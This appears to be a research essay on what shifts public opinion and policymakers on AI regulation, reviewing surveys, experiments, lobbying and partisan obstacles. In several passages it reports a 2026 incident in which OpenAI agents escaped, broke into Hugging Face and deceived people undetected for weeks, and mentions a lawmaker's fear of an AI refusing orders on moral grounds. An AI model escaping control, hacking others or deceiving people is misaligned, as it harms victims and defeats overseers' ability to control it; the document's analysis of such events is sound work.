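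The comments changed opinions, and the change was still there days later. Workers who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions on AI decisions about parole and restraining orders hardly changed. Sceptics became more favourable after reading good news about AI, and supporters became less favourable after reading bad news, so people were not just accepting only what fitted their existing views.

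Good news had a somewhat stronger effect than bad news, so companies could offset a campaign about AI's dangers by advertising its benefits. Opinions may also have been easier to change then than in 2026, since only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT. The workers had to rate each comment and explain which one persuaded them most, which takes more thought than most people give to the news.

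### Which harms make people act?

Legislators notice people who sign petitions or write to them more than people who agree with a survey question. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a randomised trial of willingness to act that Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

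The index probably ranks the harms against each other, since its top score is exactly 100, so it does not show how many people each harm persuaded. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post does not specify which harms the signers had read about. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the researchers could not assign it at random, and people already inclined to sign may have been angrier from the start.

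Messages about extinction also came last in an American study. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people sets of four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.

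This ranking does not measure persuasion, because people can find a message compelling when they already agree with it. Trippenbach and his co-authors also want to mobilise the public, and argue for doing so by appealing to everyday concerns. People in their focus groups cared about losing work to AI but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which would fit the middling score for jobs in Britain. None of the six themes covered an agent that breaks into computers without killing anyone.

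### Job losses in eleven countries

How strictly people want AI regulated depends on what they expect in return for lost jobs. Social Europe, an online magazine, published results from a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when AI also created new jobs.

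The situation mattered at least as much as ideology. When there were new jobs, the predicted preference fell below "moderate" regulation for everyone except people on the left, whose preference was only slightly above that level. People also wanted looser rules when firms profited than when they did not, which suggests they object most to job losses that benefit nobody. A company that convinces the public its agents will create work could therefore weaken demand for limits, whether or not the agents are safe.

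These answers concern policy as well as worry, but they do not show anyone changing their mind, because a person can consistently want strict rules in one situation and loose rules in another. If respondents saw all three situations in turn, they may also have exaggerated the contrast between them. Fieldwork began in spring 2024, so the survey cannot show how people reacted to the incidents of 2026.

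### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University about the danger of extinction from AI. After his 13-minute talk, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of the about 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

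Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between wide bands, such as 40–60%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no questions about particular laws.

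Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. However, people reported their prior knowledge only afterwards, and being persuaded that evening could have made them feel that they had known little before.

This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was far above the 16% that AI researchers gave in a similar survey in 2023. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Some of the 40 people who answered only the survey before the talk may have left unconvinced. The speaker was one of the study's two authors.

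AI specialists may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave 111 of them one of four readings, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article about AI. Their views did not shift significantly. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study may have missed small or moderate differences between the texts.

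### Telling people about the break-in

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing how people react to the break-in at Hugging Face. It ran dial tests, in which people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women, in separate groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one round in late July and another in August.

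In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described OpenAI's agents escaping, hacking others and deceiving people. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups. Catastrophe had sounded like conjecture to participants in July, but in August they had a real case to think of.

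Most people asked about the break-in had not heard of it before, which may help explain why polls moved so little. The story seems to have increased worry more than support for limits. Participants in July had already backed six specific measures, including a kill switch and government testing, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" as a general idea.

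Engagious gives no figures for the effect, and it also changed other parts of the script. The August version, for example, admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The two rounds were also weeks apart, and there was no control group. The results still suggest that an incident without deaths can alarm people when it is told as a story of escape and deception. A script that stressed how Hugging Face's defenders had stopped the agents might have reassured the same people.

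### What the correlations add

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany to examine who supports AI rules, but the survey does not show what would change their minds. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political leaning and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The link with adequacy is unsurprising, because people who think the rules are too weak already want stronger ones.

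News about victims may raise public interest in regulating AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction warnings of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose death led to a lawsuit. Searches indicate interest, which is part of salience, but not whether people support regulation. Other news that week could also have contributed to the rise.

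### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Did support for policy change? | Did the effect last beyond the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about energy use | Slightly | Not measured |
| Identifiable victims | Not measured, though searches rose | Not measured |
| Account of a real incident | Specific measures already had support | Not measured |
| Comments by experts | Yes, on some government uses of AI | Yes, for four to seven days |
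| Personal experience of an algorithm | No | No effect to last |
| Job losses | Yes, depending on profits and new jobs | Not measured |

The expert comments may have had a lasting effect more because of their content than because experts made them. Brodeur and colleagues found that attributing the same environmental text to a scientist or a journalist made little difference. None of these studies varied how many experts agreed, so they cannot show whether a consensus would persuade people more than a warning from one expert.

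Personal stories do not always work. One of the mental health messages in the American ranking was written in the voice of someone who had come to doubt reality because of an AI therapist, and it did so badly that it lowered the overall result for that theme. Children may matter more than storytelling, since all three messages about them did well. In focus groups, people kept mentioning Raine and Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old from Florida.

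### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment has come to light that compares a harmless AI incident with a harmful one, or that tests a live demonstration of dangerous behaviour or an insider's resignation. Researchers could make the comparison by randomly assigning people to four groups:

- One group reads nothing about AI.
- One reads that an agent broke into a hospital's network and that the hospital's defences stopped it.
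- One reads about the same break-in, but learns that an engineer stopped the agent by luck.
- One reads that the agent shut down equipment and several patients died.

All participants would then say whether they supported particular limits, such as required human approval or a licence, and what they would give up for them. Asking what they would give up matters because most people already support limits that seem to have no drawbacks, which leaves little room for support to rise. Some participants should also hear the opposing case, and all should answer again a month later.

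Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 75% of people who read the lucky version wanted a licence, compared with 80% of those who read about deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090 people per group. If a third dropped out before the follow-up, they would have to recruit about 6,500 in total.

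The study would have to tell participants that the deadly version was imaginary, and imagined disasters can provoke stronger reactions than real ones, so it might overstate the effect of deaths. If the lucky version raised support for restrictions nearly as much, campaigners would have good reason to publicise near misses. If only the deadly version raised support, a government that waited for public pressure would probably act too late to prevent the first serious harm.

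## What moves policymakers, and what holds them back?

Governments can act without public pressure, because officials also respond to experts, lobbyists, colleagues and their own worries. Researchers know less about these influences than about public opinion. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees, notes that little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. The main experiments on officials measured what gets their attention or changes their opinions, but none measured votes on AI.

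### Emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes American state legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021 they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. Each office received one of six randomly chosen versions, which combined three kinds of content with two ways of presenting AI, as a matter of economic and international competition or of ethics.

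| Content | What the email offered | Engagement compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Background (the control) | Basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website | |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet | 28% higher |
| Narrative | A story about AI | 34% higher |

One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. They concluded that stories engaged offices as well as expert information did, and that ethics interested legislators as much as competition did, whatever their party.

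The percentages are relative increases. For example, if 10% of the control group had engaged, 12.8% of the expert information group and 13.4% of the story group would have engaged.

The experiment measured clicks and webinar registrations. It is good evidence about how to get legislators to read about AI, but it does not show what they do afterwards, such as how they vote. A click takes a second, and an aide may have made it. A legislator who opposes regulation might read about AI to argue against regulating it, and some of the material, such as the story about China, could make a reader want fewer limits.

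Legislative offices engaged more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The legislatures with the fewest staff probably need information most, but they are the hardest to reach.

Other research measured co-sponsorship, which is closer to a vote. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Adam Zelizer found that state legislators became more likely to co-sponsor pending bills after he briefed them on the bills. Their office mates also became more likely to co-sponsor, which suggests that a campaign doesn't need to reach every legislator directly. But co-sponsoring a bill is easier than voting for it against the wishes of a party leader or a large employer.

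### Does evidence change officials' minds?

Officials seem to change their opinions when they see good evidence. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, showed local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Their beliefs and preferences moved towards the evidence, whether the findings were more welcome to their own party or to the other. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got nearly identical results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show that other officials would react the same way.

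Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a later experiment in which researchers showed 232 elected local officials evidence about rent control, cash assistance, a method of reducing crime and self-defence laws. Strong evidence, drawn from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence, drawn from a small study or an anecdote, barely changed it. A story may therefore get an official to open an email without changing the official's position.

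*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) found that local policymakers care little about how researchers got their results. In a conjoint experiment in November 2025, 1,713 local policymakers read summaries of two imaginary programmes, each covering up to 15 features, and said which, if either, they would recommend.

| Difference between programmes | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
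|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Lower cost instead of higher | 5.7 |
| A good fit with existing processes instead of a poor one | 5.4 |
| A statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| A randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2, which could be chance |

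Participants also assumed that a programme with a large effect had better research behind it, even when the method was the same. This seems to conflict with the experiment on 232 officials, in which the quality of evidence made a large difference. This may be because those officials judged one policy at a time, while the conjoint participants had many features to compare and may have looked for the simplest one. The two groups also did different jobs, since only 2.5% of the 1,713 conjoint participants held elected office.

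These experiments were not about AI, but they suggest why it is hard to win support for early limits on AI agents. A rule meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened has no measured effect. Officials who look first for a large effect may prefer a programme with visible results, even if the rule would do more good. The importance of existing processes is also consistent with how quickly agencies responded when they already had power over cars, aircraft and markets.

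### What officials think about AI

Local US officials became much more supportive of regulating AI after ChatGPT's release. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

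No AI disaster happened between the two surveys, so officials can evidently come to favour regulation without one. But officials can agree that the government should regulate AI without committing to a particular limit. Most of these officials also did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, which makes it easier to support regulation in principle.

State legislators were worried about AI even before ChatGPT was released. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Fewer (45%) supported a specific requirement that companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

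Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and opinion formers in Washington, conducted between February and April 2026. AI was among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation for 51% of respondents, followed by cryptocurrencies (34%) and health care costs (27%). The survey ended months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident cannot explain the result. The answers do not show how many respondents wanted strict limits, since someone could support a federal law because it would replace stricter state laws.

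By May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems (lgonza, 2026). The statement is part of a campaign by ControlAI, an organisation that opposes the development of superintelligence. The forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that, among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about half signed after meeting ControlAI. lgonza and the post's co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who refuse.

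The signatures did not change the British government's position on a ban. In September, Alex Sobel, a member of parliament who supports the campaign, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back it but was considering narrower measures on national security risks.

Many officials do not feel they understand AI well enough to regulate it. In the surveys of local officials, 52% said they lacked the information to make decisions about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* found that only 23% of British members of parliament felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that just 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to oversee it. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's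 AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their "boss wants to do something on AI".

### Competition with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development because it would "lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call. The argument is that if American companies stop while Chinese ones continue, dangerous systems will still appear, and a rival government will control them.

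This is a serious objection to a pause by one country alone, but a much weaker one to limits on how people use AI within a country. For example, requiring a person to approve an agent's bank transfers would not directly slow the training of models, although it could reduce the income that pays for training. China also restricts its own companies, including through security assessments for chatbots.

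It is hard to tell how many legislators the argument persuades. In the email experiment, offices were no more interested in competition than in ethics. When Jacobson and colleagues had legislators choose between AI's benefits for innovation and its social and ethical risks, 70% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought the risks were the major concern. But both studies were done before ChatGPT, when fewer politicians saw AI as a race.

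### The president's veto

President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He can veto any bill that Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Democrats won both houses in November, but they would still need many Republican votes to override him. They would also need some Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, where 41 senators can block a vote.

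Congress could attach limits on AI to a bill that President Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill, so that he would have to accept or reject them together. He would still have influence over the limits, because his allies would negotiate the final text. His opposition has not been total, since he signed the White House accord on auditors. He may accept measures that companies have already agreed to, but this would favour the weakest measures.

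### Lobbying and election money

AI companies meet officials far more often than their critics do. lgonza and a co-author counted 314 meetings about AI at Britain's technology ministry between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone from outside industry. Ministers therefore heard the industry's account of AI most often. They have good reasons to meet companies, though, so these figures do not prove that the companies got what they wanted.

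American companies have also increased their lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

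Cryptocurrency companies had used similar tactics in 2024, when their political committee Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, but Trump won Ohio by 11 points the same day, so the money may not have decided the result. Other politicians could still take his defeat as a warning, so a company may influence many legislators by spending heavily against one.

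Lawmakers sometimes regulate AI despite industry opposition. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill requiring insurers to test their AI systems for discrimination and report the results. According to Jacobson and colleagues, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for major changes. It passed without Republican support. But the researchers studied only laws that passed, so their cases leave out any bills that lobbyists blocked.

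### The fight over state laws

Many companies and Republicans want a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI. They argue that developers cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents answer that Congress has passed hardly any AI rules of its own, so overriding state laws would leave almost no rules in place.

In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of a budget bill that passed 215 to 214. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the defence bill later that year. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal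 any state law by itself, and Illinois adopted its audit law seven months later.

Most congressional aides seem to prefer a mixture of federal and state rules. In a survey reported in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% wanted this mixture and 37% wanted federal rules only, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. HillFaith does not report how many aides answered. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes aides as the people who draft America's laws, but they work for elected members.

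The dispute over overriding state laws divides people who otherwise agree on limiting AI. The original FRONTIER Act was unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats because of its three-year override of state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. A legislator who wants strict rules could therefore vote against a federal safety bill because it would weaken the rules already in force in California.

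### Party division

Democratic and Republican officials disagree less about AI's risks than about what the government should do. Among the 129 state legislators, 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 8% of Republicans wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans also gave much more weight than Democrats to what private companies say. Hatz and colleagues found that local officials from the two parties also had similar expectations of AI's effects but different views on policy.

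Whether AI divides the parties depends partly on which problem a bill is meant to solve. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law that required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Jacobson and colleagues think the parties can agree more easily on new problems, such as decisions that nobody can explain, than on ones they already argue about.

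An agent that breaks into computers seems to be a new problem of this kind. Neither party has a reason to defend it, and members of both proposed limits in 2026. But creating an agency to license AI agents would revive an old argument about the size of government. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

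The partisan divide may be growing. Before the June 2026 primaries, Penta scored 161 congressional candidates on a scale from −100, for shutting AI down, to +100, for unleashing it. Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. The scores are based on public statements and records, which candidates may exaggerate to win a primary. Those statements could still matter after the primary, because other politicians and voters follow them. According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), state legislators take up issues that national politicians and local voters care about, and a party's politically engaged supporters have the most influence.

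### Rival committees and other priorities

AI affects so many policies that several committees and departments have a claim to regulate it. Some bills rely on the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, while one from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan argued for the Commerce Department because the public could see its work, which it can't do with national security agencies.

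These are reasonable disagreements, and there is little direct evidence that committees are blocking bills to protect their own power. Having several possible committees can also help a sponsor. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for presenting AI as part of whichever policy field offers the best chance of success. A sponsor who expects defeat over civil rights might present the same rule as consumer protection. But several partial bills can divide supporters who could pass a single bill if they united behind it.

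Congress also has little time. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in September that he doubted an AI bill would get a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that week, even though an Anthropic researcher's warning was getting wide news coverage. In an earlier poll on Capitol Hill, apparently from early 2024, only 13% of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, while 82% expected it to renew the law on the aviation regulator (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*). The aviation law was about to expire, whereas Congress had no deadline for regulating AI.

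Voters gave legislators little reason to change these priorities, since AI came up in the November exit poll mainly in connection with data centres. A member of Congress may get less credit from constituents for spending a year on limits for AI agents than for blocking a power line.

### What visible harm would change

A disaster would make some of these obstacles much smaller, but it would hardly affect others.

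| Obstacle | Would visible harm remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition with China | Only in some cases | An accident with American AI would weaken the argument, while a Chinese attack would strengthen it |
| The president's veto | Possibly | Blocking a popular bill after deaths would carry a high political price |
| Lobbying and election money | Partly | Companies would find it harder to kill a bill but could still weaken it |
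| The fight over state laws | No | More states would pass laws, and companies would want a single standard even more |
| Party division | Partly | Both parties might want a law but disagree about how strict to make it |
| Rival committees | No | More of them would want a role |
| Other priorities | Yes, for a while | AI would dominate the news until something replaced it |

The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, changed President George W. Bush's mind about creating a department of homeland security but did not persuade Congress to simplify its own oversight. Bush at first opposed the department, then proposed one himself in June 2002, and Congress approved it that November. But the committees that had overseen the old agencies kept much of their power. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks found that the new department's leaders had to answer to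 88 committees and subcommittees.

A disaster caused by AI agents would probably be harder to act on than those attacks. The president and Congress could blame the attacks on a foreign enemy, but some of the companies responsible for an AI disaster might be large employers, political donors and military suppliers.

### The case for restraint

Some policymakers oppose early limits because they think the limits would do more harm than good. In 2019, for example, Idaho legislators considered a bill on algorithms that help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The first version required proof that these systems were free of bias. Mark Manweiler, who represented the state's criminal defence lawyers, called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". He argued that the existing system, in which defendants pay to be released, was already unfair and that algorithms could help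 replace it. Restricting the algorithms could therefore keep more poor defendants in jail.

AI agents raise the same issue. A rule that slows down an agent in a hospital may prevent a dangerous mistake, but it may also leave patients waiting for an overworked person to decide. The harm from the delay is easy to miss because nobody reports it as an AI incident.

Idaho's legislators compromised by dropping the requirement to prove fairness, which was hard to meet, and instead requiring companies to let the public inspect how the algorithms worked. That version passed unanimously. It let people look for bias without first banning the systems, though it did not prevent bias.

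Opponents of new rules also say that existing law is enough. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Breaking into a computer is a crime in the United States, but the main federal hacking law covers only intentional acts, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Victims can also sue, but damages can only compensate for some harms, such as a company's lost data, and can't compensate a person who has died.

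A better argument for legislative restraint is that many legislators admit they do not understand AI. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, so that Congress could then put some of them into law. Companies know more about their systems than legislators do, but OpenAI still missed for weeks the signs that its agents had escaped. Officials who cannot write good rules will also struggle to tell whether a company's rules are adequate. Independent testing would help with both problems, since it would give officials information without requiring them to decide at once which agents to forbid.

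Policymakers therefore have the most reason to hold back from rules that cover many harmless uses or rely on tests nobody can yet perform. They have less reason to hold back from a narrow limit on actions that people cannot undo, such as deleting a hospital's records, because a short delay usually does little harm compared with the possible damage.

### What officials say and what preceded their actions

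Officials say they want to hear from researchers. In the survey of state legislators, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second among seven groups they should listen to about AI's ethical and social effects. A comparison of two Colorado bills offers some evidence that legislators do listen. No academics testified on the 2021 insurance bill, which passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and that bill won more Republican votes. But only two witnesses opposed the second bill, which may have mattered just as much.

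Industries threatened by AI have also influenced legislation. In Idaho, the head of the American Bail Coalition strongly supported the bill on algorithms. His industry would lose business if courts replaced cash bail, but he stressed transparency rather than his members' income. If AI agents start to replace lawyers, accountants or estate agents, those groups might likewise support limits to protect their business, while arguing on grounds of safety.

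States introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, but Jacobson and colleagues found only five enacted measures that regulated AI. In their survey, 96% of legislators supported careful management of AI. The contrast suggests that legislators' stated support for careful management is a poor guide to what a legislature will pass. It does not prove that they were insincere, because most bills of any kind fail.

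Federal policymakers' statements and actions have differed too. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a study of how AI first got onto the federal agenda, found that policymakers often mentioned ethics but paid less attention to events and statistics that showed social and ethical harm than to those about the economy and international rivalry, and little attention overall to the former. Their broad statements about ethics often did not lead to specific policies, perhaps because nobody had workable ones to offer. By contrast, ControlAI brought British politicians both a warning and a proposal. In March 2026 eleven members of parliament sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

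Lawmakers who agree that AI is dangerous may still want different laws. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, one member worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another worried about pornographic fakes (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). A third feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force for "moral" reasons, which is almost the opposite of the usual worry about autonomous weapons.

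Public concern about AI does not seem to be enough to make policymakers act. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which examines how governments ask the public for comments on AI, concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found one exception in American debates about AI: the public influenced policymakers when it discussed the economy. If that is still true, complaints about jobs and electricity bills will probably move legislators sooner than fear of what an AI agent might do.
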